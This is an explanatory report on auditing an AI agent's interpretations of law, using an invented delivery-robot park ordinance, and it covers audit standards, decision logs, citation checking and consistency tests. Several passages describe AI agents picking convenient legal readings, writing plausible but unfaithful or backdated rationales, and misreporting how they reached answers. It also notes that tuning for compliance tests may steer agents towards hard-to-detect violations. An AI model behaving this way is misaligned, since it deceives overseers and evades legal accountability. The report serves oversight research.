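# Auditing an AI agent's interpretations of the legal rules it applies

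## What it means for an AI agent to read the law, and what an audit would check

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It may negotiate a purchase, publish software or dispatch a delivery, and laws apply to all of these activities. Legislatures write laws in ordinary language, and people disagree about what the words cover. An agent that has to obey a law must therefore decide what the law means for the case at hand before acting. The agent's reading of a legal text is the meaning it gives the text when applying it to particular facts. The agent's overseer is whoever checks those readings, and may be its developer, its deployer, an outside auditor or a public authority.

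An audit checks which meaning of a legal rule the agent applied and what it did next, so an overseer can say that the agent "read" the rule without making a claim about whether it has a mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on fitting AI systems to law, likewise uses verbs such as "reason" and "act" only for simplicity.

### Law-following AI

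*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users want them to. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, but only within legal bounds. It refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but weighs legal consequences like any other drawback, and breaks the law when that serves the principal and it expects to get away with it.

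The two often behave alike. A competent henchman avoids most crimes because getting caught would bring its principal lawsuits or disgrace. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows the law. An overseer also has to learn what the agent thought the law required and whether that affected what it did.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and much less about niche rules. They are open to agents taking some legal risk, and they think the case for their proposal is strongest where agents exercise government power.

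More than forty scholars from law, computer science and neighboring fields met in Cambridge in August 2025 to examine law-following AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) makes the general case for it. An agent that only does what its user intends will also do what a malicious user intends, so it needs a further constraint. Developers could choose moral principles for it to follow, but law has advantages over these. Democratic legislatures enact it, and it comes from a short list of recognized sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions. Its prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones, and there are established procedures for settling disputes about them.

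Building obedience to the law into the agent also helps where lawsuits and prosecutions are weak deterrents. Immunity rules, indemnities and the prospect of pardons shield government officials from much of the liability that private people face, and the threat of prison does not deter an agent. The workshop's participants disagreed about private companies, with some thinking that liability would give firms enough reason to obey the law. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

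Older schemes for law-abiding machines left interpretation to programmers, who would translate a small set of rules into code before deployment. Language models can work from the text of a statute, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose an agent that follows the law in general, including rules that nobody programmed into it. Such an agent must interpret the law itself, at the time it acts.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that the agent should consult a human lawyer in some situations, but that consulting one on every legal question would reduce its efficiency enough to make the whole proposal much less attractive. A delivery agent, for example, might face the same small legal question hundreds of times a day.

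The plan therefore depends on agents reading law well. On LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in the spring of 2025. These results measure ability, but Kolt and colleagues point out that evaluations seldom measure whether an agent uses accepted methods of interpretation, or complies with the law at all, while it is doing some other task.

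### How lawyers settle what a rule means

Those accepted methods have names. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for the US Congress, describes the main ones.

Ordinary meaning is what a legal text would convey to ordinary speakers of the language. When a statute does not define a word, courts usually start by presuming that it has its ordinary meaning. To find that meaning, they consult their own sense of the language, dictionaries and sometimes large databases of text. They drop the presumption when the word turns out to be a technical term.

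Textualism is the practice of interpreting a law by the meaning of its words. A textualist asks what a reasonable English speaker would mean by them, and gives little weight to records of the legislature's debates when the text is clear.

Purposivism is interpreting a law by the aim the legislature passed it to serve. A purposivist works out what problem a reasonable legislator was trying to solve, then prefers the interpretation that helps solve it.

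A canon of construction is a traditional rule of thumb for interpreting legal texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) divides canons into semantic ones, which are presumptions about language, and substantive ones, which favor certain outcomes. The rule of lenity is substantive because it resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

Brannon explains that textualists and purposivists both usually regard the legislature's actual intention about the case at hand as unknowable, so both construct an objective intention instead. Textualists construct it from what the words would convey, while purposivists construct it from what the lawmakers were trying to do.

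### A delivery robot at the park gate

In 1958, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller had a famous debate about a ban on vehicles in a park, and lawyers have been adding hard cases since. Brannon lists bicycles, baby strollers, golf carts, drones, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, and a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

In this invented version, a city ordinance says, "No person shall operate a vehicle in a city park." A delivery company's AI agent routes orders and controls a wheeled robot, about knee-high, that carries groceries at walking pace. The path through the park is shorter than the road around it, and the agent must decide whether to send the robot through.

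Several readings of the ordinance would allow the robot in. In everyday speech, "vehicle" may suggest something a person rides in or drives, like a car or truck, and the robot looks more like a shopping cart. A purposivist might argue that the council wanted to protect pedestrians from danger and noise, and that a quiet machine moving at walking pace causes little of either. If the ordinance carries a criminal penalty and these arguments leave it ambiguous, the rule of lenity favors the company.

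Other readings of the ordinance would keep the robot out. A dictionary may define a vehicle as a means of carrying people or goods, which fits the robot. If the next section of the ordinance exempts wheelchairs and baby carriages, a lawyer would infer that the council thought "vehicle" broad enough to cover such things, since otherwise it would not have needed the exemption. One of the semantic canons holds that mentioning some things excludes others, so the robot would not be exempt. The ordinance's purpose can also support a ban if the council wanted parks free of commercial traffic, because a company that sends one robot will probably send hundreds.

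If the council passed the ordinance in 1960, nobody had delivery robots in mind. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment. But a fixed meaning can cover new things, and Brannon describes courts concluding that an old text plainly covers something its drafters never saw.

An agent under pressure to deliver might also reason that the ordinance forbids a "person" to operate a vehicle, and that no person is operating the robot because the agent is not a legal person. The same reasoning would let a driverless truck cross the lawn. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the agent should follow the rules that would apply if it were a human actor, which would rule out this reading.

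### The yardstick problem

An auditor needs a standard of correctness to judge whether the agent read the ordinance correctly. There are at least four candidates, and they lead to different conclusions about the robot.

The auditor could ask what a court would probably hold. Suppose the state's courts have already ruled that a similar ban covers electric scooters. A careful lawyer would expect the same result for the robot, and the agent should go around. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human institution with authority to settle the matter. It also gives the auditor something to check, since courts eventually rule on some questions. But many rules never come before a court. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind rules that bind the executive branch of government, but few people would litigate a small fine for a grocery robot either.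 If no judge has ruled or is likely to, the auditor has little to check a prediction against.

There also need to be limits on what an agent can base its predictions of court rulings on. An agent might predict a favorable ruling because it could hide the evidence or intimidate a juror, but that prediction has no bearing on whether the conduct is legal. Similarly, when federal judges in the United States have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law, they may not base the prediction on a justice's known willingness to take bribes. Nor may the delivery agent rely on the fact that the city never fines robots, because that is a prediction about enforcement.

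A survey of ordinary speakers might lead to the opposite result. Suppose the auditor shows residents the ordinance and a photograph of the robot, and most say it is not a vehicle. Under this standard, the robot is allowed in, regardless of what the courts said about scooters. The best argument for the standard is fairness, because people have to live under laws that they read without a lawyer, and an agent that reads the words as they do will not surprise them. Judges of all persuasions accept ordinary meaning as a starting point, and every member of the Supreme Court in 2023 had invoked it, according to Brannon.

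But in many cases ordinary meaning is only a starting point. A court would consider the exemption for baby carriages and the scooter ruling, but a resident who sees only one sentence of the ordinance does not know about either. People also disagree about common words. In a case about what it means to "use" a gun, Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent made an argument that sounds obvious but did not persuade the majority: someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with it, not whether you keep your grandfather's on display.

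A developer could instead prescribe an interpretive method and have the auditor check that the agent followed it. Some choice of method is hard to avoid. Kolt and colleagues list it among the decisions designers must make, and participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist. Suppose the instructions say to begin with a dictionary, then read the surrounding sections, and turn to purpose only if doubt remains. The dictionary definition covers the robot, the exemption confirms that reading, and the agent keeps the robot out. Under purposivist instructions, the agent would focus on the danger to walkers and would probably send the robot through. The advantage of a prescribed method is that the auditor can follow it step by step, even on a question that no court or survey has addressed.

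But a method rarely dictates the answer. The Congressional Research Service describes one canon that applies a phrase at the end of a list to every item, and another that applies it only to the last item. The Supreme Court has used both, depending on context. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), a dispute about acting officials, the majority and the dissent considered many of the same materials but weighed them differently and reached opposite results. Somebody must also choose the method, and that choice is not neutral, because legal rules often divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and corporations. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop proceedings that law-following agents would carry out such interpretive choices automatically and on a large scale.

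The most permissive standard accepts any reading within a reasonable range, so going through the park and going around it both pass. A reading fails only if no competent interpreter would defend it in good faith, and the argument that no "person" operates the robot plausibly fails on that ground. O'Keefe and colleagues want an overseer to be able to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or merely rationalizing, and this standard comes close to that test. It does not penalize an agent for taking one side of a question that divides judges. It still rejects radically unorthodox conclusions that an agent reaches through its own analysis, which O'Keefe and colleagues think would threaten the stability of the legal order if agents acted on them.

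The weakness of accepting a range of readings is that the agent can pick whichever one is convenient. For example, it might read "vehicle" narrowly when cutting through the park saves it ten minutes, and broadly when it drafts a complaint to the city about a competitor's robots. Switching between the readings this way is indefensible, even though each is defensible by itself. The auditor also needs a way to find the limits of the range, perhaps by asking many competent interpreters the same question and seeing how much their answers vary.

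Under these assumptions, an agent that sends the robot through the park passes under the ordinary-speaker and reasonable-range standards but fails under the predicted-ruling and dictionary-first standards. An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the result can therefore approve or condemn the same trip, so the overseer has to choose the standard beforehand. It is sensible to use a predicted ruling where there are past decisions to predict from and a reasonable range where there are none.

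The overseer also has to decide how much legal doubt to tolerate. If the agent puts the chance of an adverse ruling at one in five, someone must have decided whether that is low enough. O'Keefe and colleagues do not give a figure, but they doubt that an agent should never take an action that may be unlawful. People do not meet that standard, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

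### Three questions for an audit

Once the standard is set, the auditor checks whether the agent recorded its interpretation of the law for the robot's trip, whether that interpretation is defensible, and whether the agent acted on it. An agent can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

Without a record, an auditor may have nothing to assess. The agent may have sent the robot through the park because the path was short, without noticing the ordinance. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose testing whether agents inquire into the legality of their planned actions, and how well they identify legally relevant facts. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, add a practical reason for keeping records: people need to understand an agent's rationale to assign liability for its decision or to contest it. The evidence of whether the agent considered the law is its log,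 especially its written rationale, which is the reasons it records for its reading of the law.

The choice of standard matters when an auditor judges whether a reading is defensible. An agent that writes "no person is operating this robot" and acts on it has recorded and followed its reading, but the reading is still a bad one. To judge defensibility, the auditor examines the arguments in the rationale, the agent's answers when the auditor repeats or rewords the question, and the verdicts of other AI models, lay speakers and lawyers on the same facts.

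The hardest thing for an auditor to establish is that the agent's reading of the rule determined its action. Suppose the agent always logs that the robot is too small and slow to count as a vehicle, but the auditor finds that it uses the park only when an order is late. A purposivist would defend the logged reading, but the route depends on the deadline. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the decision. Training may make this worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who tune a system to score well on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently steer it towards violations that are hard to detect.

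In December 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh reported in Reason that Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, had written an opinion with a footnote giving instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order". She was concerned about a lawyer who had answered questions at a hearing by reading from AI output. Volokh said it was unclear whether such a note would affect any AI program's behavior. An audit could settle a question like that by changing the rule while keeping the facts the same, to see whether the agent's verdict changes, and by observing what the agent does when it is free to act.

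## Written rationales: what a log of the agent's legal reasons can show

The easiest evidence to get about how an agent reads a law is what the agent wrote when it applied that law. A developer can have the agent log its legal reasons whenever a rule might affect its plans, and an auditor can read the log months later without running the model. But an entry such as "ordinance checked, trip lawful" records only a verdict, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the agent noticed the exemption for baby carriages.

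### What an entry should contain

A log entry should let someone who wasn't involved redo the legal analysis. The table below gives an example entry for the delivery robot at the park gate, in which the agent decides to send the robot around the park. The ordinance and the court ruling are fictional.

| Field | Entry for one delivery |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Parks ordinance, section 4: "No person shall operate a vehicle in a city park." Adopted 1960. Text copied from the city's website today at 14:02 |
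| Facts relied on | The robot is knee-high, carries groceries and moves at walking pace. The shorter path crosses the park |
| Disputed term | "vehicle" |
| Readings considered | (a) Something a person rides in or drives. (b) Any means of carrying people or goods |
| Reading chosen, and why | (b). Section 5 exempts wheelchairs and baby carriages, and the city would not have needed that exemption under a narrow meaning |
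| Sources | Sections 4 and 5; a dictionary definition; a state appeals court ruling that a similar ban covers electric scooters, with the passage copied |
| Confidence | 80 percent that a court would apply the ban to the robot |
| Action | Send the robot by road, ten minutes longer |
| Time of writing | 14:03, before the robot left at 14:05 |

Each entry copies the rule's text because cities amend their ordinances, and an auditor who looks up section 4 a year later may find different words. It names the disputed term so that the auditor can find every entry in which the agent interpreted "vehicle" and check whether the agent switched readings when convenient. It includes the rejected reading to show whether the agent identified the ambiguity.

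The confidence figure lets the overseer apply its own limit on legal risk. Over many entries, the auditor can also check whether the agent's 80 percent predictions come true about 80 percent of the time, at least for questions that a court eventually answers.

The log should take the times and the actual route from the dispatch system and the robot's location data, not from the agent. An agent that sets its own timestamps could write its reasons after the trip and backdate them.

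Logging need not slow the agent down much. If the agent passes the same park three hundred times a day, it can write one full entry and refer to it on later trips, as long as it checks that the ordinance and the facts have not changed. Switching to a larger robot, for example, would require a new entry.

### Judging a decision by its stated reasons

US courts have long reviewed officials' decisions by examining the reasons the officials gave for them. The main rule for this review comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The Commission thought that established court decisions about managers' duties required this, but the Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers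 also defended the order with policy reasons drawn from the Commission's experience. The Court refused to uphold the order on those grounds because the Commission had not relied on them when it acted.

The Court sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time for the policy reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. So the doctrine can make the agency decide properly even when the outcome doesn't change.

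An overseer could apply the same rule to an agent and judge each action only by the grounds in its log entry. Suppose the agent sends the robot through the park because it misread the exemption in section 5. A good lawyer might defend the trip by invoking lenity, but the trip would still fail the audit. The developer could have the agent reconsider the exemption and write a new entry, but that entry would cover only later trips.

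The bar on after-the-fact reasons follows from *Chenery*. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the government's decision to end a program that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. Nine months after that decision, a new secretary had written a memorandum defending it. The Court refused to consider any reasons in the memorandum that went beyond the original ones. An agency may elaborate on its first explanation or make a new decision with new reasons.

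The case for this bar is even stronger with language models. If an auditor asks the agent a week later why the robot took the path, the model generates a new answer from the question and whatever records are available to it. That answer may have little to do with the processing that chose the path, so the entry needs a reliable timestamp.

Reasons on record can also be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Court held that the decision itself was within the range of reasonable choices, but it sent the matter back because the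 stated reason appeared to be contrived (a pretext, in legal terms).

Nothing in Ross's memorandum revealed the pretext. To show it, the challengers needed documents that courts do not normally consider in such cases. The Court also stressed that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated reason. An auditor who sees only the agent's finished entries is like a court that sees only the memorandum. To look for pretext, the auditor also needs the instructions the agent received, its earlier drafts and its messages to other systems.

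One limit of the analogy with agencies is that the law does not hold courts to the same standard. As the Court acknowledged in *Chenery*, an appeals court may uphold a lower court's correct judgment for reasons the lower court never gave. The law is stricter with agencies because legislatures give them choices that a court cannot make for them.

How much an agent's stated reasons matter depends on the overseer's standard. If the standard is a predicted court ruling, a bad argument for the correct reading does no harm in that case, though it is a sign that the agent may misread the law in later ones. If the standard accepts any reasonable reading, the agent has a real choice, and its stated reason for that choice matters more.

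It would be odd to reject an agent's log merely because it is incomplete. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that judicial opinions often intentionally omit parts of the reasoning that produced them. An opinion justifies a result, and lawyers do not treat it as a transcript of the judge's thinking.

But a judicial opinion has protections that a log lacks. The losing side has a strong incentive to attack its argument, and a higher court may hear the attack. Judges also sometimes change their vote because they cannot write a convincing opinion for it, whereas a language model can write a fluent case for either side of the park question in seconds. Unlike the court in the census case, however, the overseer can run the agent again on the same facts.

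### Logging and explanation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, but not logs of legal reasons. Under Article 12, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the article requires logs to include the period of each use and the database searched, among other things.

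The robot's entry into the park at 14:07 is plainly an event, but the agent's reason for thinking the ordinance allowed it may not be. A company could probably comply with Article 12 without logging that reason.

The logging duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it after delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, as amended, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. These include hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and helping judges interpret the law, but probably not the work of a grocery robot.

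The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) comes closer to requiring interpretive reasons. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system, affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, and, in their view, has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

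Suppose a benefits office relies on an AI system and refuses someone housing aid because the system counted a lodger as part of the "household". The system's interpretation of "household" is arguably a main element of that decision, so the applicant could ask the office to explain it. But Article 86 does not mention legal interpretation. It also lets the office write the explanation after the applicant complains, so it does not guarantee a record made at the time of the decision.

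Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX of the Act (European Commission, *Article 86*, 2026) and the postponement does not cover that chapter. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

US credit law is more explicit about honesty. A lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the rules' text and purpose both require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision, so a lender may not just pick reasons that sound acceptable.

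### Do the sources exist, and do they support the claim?

An auditor can start reviewing a log entry by checking its citations. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for legal research reports in Chinese, separately checks whether a cited source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the claim it is cited to support.

Agents that cite cases from memory are likely to fail the first check. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 language models legal questions based on 1,000 US court opinions and asked them to name the cases each court had cited, without looking anything up. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The scoring is harsh because a relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But their failures matter for a log because, on tasks that required recalling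 cases, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case in more than 94 percent of their low-scoring answers instead of answering that they did not know.

Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess, which helped only a little. Two models declined to give a citation 30 and 37 percent of the time, while the third almost never declined. Correct citations stayed near zero for all three. An agent should therefore look up its sources and copy the relevant passage into the log, as in the park entry.

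In the same study, models were much better at checking a citation than at recalling one, with scores from about 40 to 96 on the checking tasks. This is useful to an auditor, who already has the citation and could use a model to check thousands of entries.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this kind of checking in more detail. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half. Some of the planted citations led to no case or to a case with a different name, and others had the wrong page, an altered quotation or a misstated holding. They also added 300 descriptions of rulings. Language models had written these descriptions, and most were wrong.

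On the test portion, GPT-5 found 58.2 percent of the errors without tools and 84.4 percent when it could search the web and a legal database, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged with those tools contained an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised fewer false alarms with the newer Opus 4.8 model. An error appeared in 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged, but it found only 62.8 percent of the errors.

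Some of the false alarms came from gaps in free legal databases. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, had missed. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds. An overseer using such a checker should give it a complete database, or it will flag genuine citations in the log as fabrications.

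GPT-5 had the most trouble with wrong page numbers, catching 52.8 percent of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to access, since many page numbers appear only in commercial databases. But access doesn't fully explain it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either replaced the case with an unrelated one or changed only the page. Verma then gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim.

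The fourteen model setups that Verma tested caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim. The scooter ruling in the park entry could have this flaw. If the cited page is about whether riders must wear helmets, it concerns scooters in parks but does not show that a robot is a vehicle.

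A stricter checker can catch more errors but also reject more valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 61 percent, but rejected 35 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong pages and rejected only 4 percent of the valid citations. Some apparent misses may be errors in the test, because legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time.

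Both studies cover citations to cases. Verma left out statutes, which an agent will often need to cite when deciding whether it may act. Statutes are easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can compare the copied text with the official version word for word. It is harder to check whether the text supports the agent's reading, because the auditor has to interpret the statute to do so.

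### Does the conclusion follow?

An entry can quote real sources accurately and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. One way to find the gap is to draw an argument graph, a diagram in which each point is a claim and lines show which claims support or undercut others. O'Keefe and colleagues report that researchers have used such graphs to analyze US trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to a fair trial). Proponents value these graphs because they lay out a justification step by step, and a reader can attach a legal source to each step.

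The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for the parts of a single step in an argument. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) illustrates it with Toulmin's own example, a man named Harry. The data is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British subject, and the warrant is the legal rule that connects them. The qualifier "presumably" shows that the rule has exceptions, and the rebuttal states one that might apply: both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

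In the park entry, the data are that the robot carries groceries, the claim is that the ban covers it, and the warrant is reading (b). The qualifier is the 80 percent. The agent recorded no rebuttal, so an auditor might ask whether the city has an exemption for delivery robots.

Software can do a stricter version of this check. Someone translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic, and a program called a solver looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If *P* stands for the premises and *H* for the conclusion, the possible results are:

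- *P* entails *H* if "*P* and not *H*" is impossible.
- *P* contradicts *H* if "*P* and *H*" is impossible.
- Otherwise *P* leaves *H* open.

The premises of the park entry are that no person may operate a vehicle in a park, that anything that carries people or goods is a vehicle, and that the robot carries goods. The conclusion is that the company may not send the robot through. A solver would show that the premises neither prove this nor rule it out, because they don't establish that the company "operates" a robot that its AI agent controls. Adding that premise makes the conclusion follow. The agent probably took it for granted, as most people would, but anyone arguing that "no person is operating it" would deny it.

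Legal writing often relies on such unstated premises. Earlier researchers had used ordinary legal interpretation to label whether conclusions followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabeled conclusions from that work using the strict definitions above. As a result, 71 conclusions that had counted as following from a clause became open, while only 14 changed from open to following.

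One of the clauses allowed the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Read strictly, the clause rules out using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

So an auditor should not fail an entry just because a solver leaves its conclusion open. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the matter, then having a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In the park case, the lawyer would answer one short question about the word "operate".

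The overseer, rather than the agent, should run the solver. Wang and colleagues had five language models translate the contract clauses into logic and then classify the conclusions as a solver would. They also ran the solver Z3 on the same formulas. The models sometimes reported that a conclusion followed, or was contradicted, when Z3 left it open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because informal reasoning passes for formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate was 28.6 percent when invalid inputs were excluded.

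A test of accuracy alone would not have shown that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was misreporting how it reached its answers. The results matched the human labels 83.0 percent of the time when the model classified the formulas itself, compared with 74.5 percent when Z3 classified them.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a small checking program that avoids the problem. It works only on the formal version of the law, and the language model cannot influence its verdict. But it can guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, and somebody still has to translate the law into them. Wang and colleagues found that when models translated a contract, they sometimes added premises that were not in it. A lawyer would need to compare the formulas with the ordinance before relying on the result.

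### What a perfect log leaves open

Even if the park entry passes every check, an entry for the opposite decision could pass too. It would adopt reading (a), cite a different dictionary, note that nobody rides in or drives the robot, and validly conclude that the ban does not apply. The auditor cannot choose between the two definitions by logic alone and needs evidence from outside the log about how competent readers understand the ordinance.

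The log also has no entry for a law that the agent never noticed. If the city requires a permit for sidewalk robots and the agent missed that requirement, even careful entries about the word "vehicle" would not reveal the omission. To find such omissions, the auditor has to start from the trips and independently list the laws that applied to them.

The log also cannot show that the agent chose the route because of the interpretation it recorded. A timestamp shows that the agent wrote the entry before the robot left, but the agent may have already chosen the route when it began writing. Experiments that swap one legal rule for another suggest that the authorities a model cites do not always determine its verdict.

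Testing whether a stated reason is faithful means changing what the model sees. Shanklin and colleagues describe two common tests. One keeps only the stated reason in the input and checks whether the model still reaches its decision. The other removes the stated reason and checks whether the model's support for the decision falls. The tests can give different results about which of two explanations is more faithful.

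The park example shows how an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the exemption for baby carriages and the scooter ruling would each be enough to keep the robot out, and the agent cites only the exemption. The exemption passes the first test because it supports the decision by itself, but it fails the second because the scooter ruling would still keep the robot out without it. The auditor would have to remove both and run the agent again to see whether it still takes the road.

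## Consistency tests: asking the same legal question in different ways

An auditor who can rerun the agent need not rely on its log and can ask it the park question again, perhaps in other words, and compare the verdicts. In a consistency test, the auditor does this systematically, asking equivalent questions, or questions related in a known way, and checking whether the answers are consistent. The flip rate is the share of question pairs on which the verdict changes.

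### Repetition, invariance and direction

In the simplest consistency test, the auditor submits the same ordinance, robot description and question twenty times. If the agent sends the robot through the park on fourteen runs and around it on six, the route depends partly on chance, even if each log entry looks sensible.

The agent has to work out the answer afresh each time. An agent that copies an earlier log entry will look perfectly consistent, even if it would reach the copied verdict on only six runs out of twenty.

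An invariance test changes a detail that should not affect the answer. The auditor might ask "Is the robot a vehicle?" and then "Does the word 'vehicle' cover the robot?", swap the order of the options "go through" and "go around", or rename the delivery company. An audit involving the park ordinance should also change who owns the robot, to check whether the agent reads the ordinance more strictly for a competitor.

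Written reasons often leave out such influences. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to human judges. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in how sympathetic a party was. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges' decisions, but they avoided mentioning it in their explanations. GPT mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61 percent of theirs. Sympathy may still have influenced a decision that is explained by precedent, so the auditor has to change the sympathetic detail and see whether the verdict changes.

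A directional test changes a fact that should matter, and the auditor knows beforehand which way the verdict should move. Suppose the auditor replaces the robot with a delivery truck. An agent that banned the robot from the park must also ban the truck, and one that allowed the robot should normally switch its verdict to a ban. The auditor could also raise the robot's weight in steps from 20 pounds to 20,000. The verdict may switch once from "allowed" to "banned", but it should not switch back as the robot gets heavier.

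None of these tests needs an answer key. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, give formulas that show why. Let *x* be the original case, *x′* the changed case, and *f* the model's verdict:

- Invariance is the share of pairs with *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*), when the change is legally irrelevant. The flip rate is 1 minus this number.
- Change alignment is the share of pairs with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), when the change should alter the outcome.

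Neither formula includes the correct verdict, so both are useful for rules that never come before a court. The auditor can show that an agent contradicts itself about robots and trucks without deciding whether a robot is a vehicle.

Deciding which changes matter still requires legal judgment. A purposivist might think that even an apparent change of wording, such as replacing "groceries" with "insulin", matters because an urgent medical delivery deserves different treatment. It is sensible to have a lawyer approve each pair before testing the agent on it. Change alignment also counts any change in the answer as a success, so when there are more than two possible answers, a model can pass by moving from one wrong answer to another. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore score correctness separately.

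### The same question twenty times

Older models often gave different answers to identical questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) started with 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

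They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, twenty times per question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Claude 3.5's answers still varied on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4 percent. They also tried 50 of the questions on o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, and its answers varied on 14 of them.

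The companies do not publish enough about their systems to determine the cause. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that different servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order, which could change the answer when the choice is close.

A question counts as unstable if even one of its twenty runs gives a different answer from the rest, so these percentages are not flip rates. Two runs picked at random disagree only 10 percent of the time when the runs split nineteen to one between the parties, but 44 percent of the time when they split fourteen to six. An auditor who reports "43 percent unstable" should also report how the runs split.

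### Rewording the question

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested rewording on five contract disputes from earlier work by the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Choi found considerable sensitivity to wording across various models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

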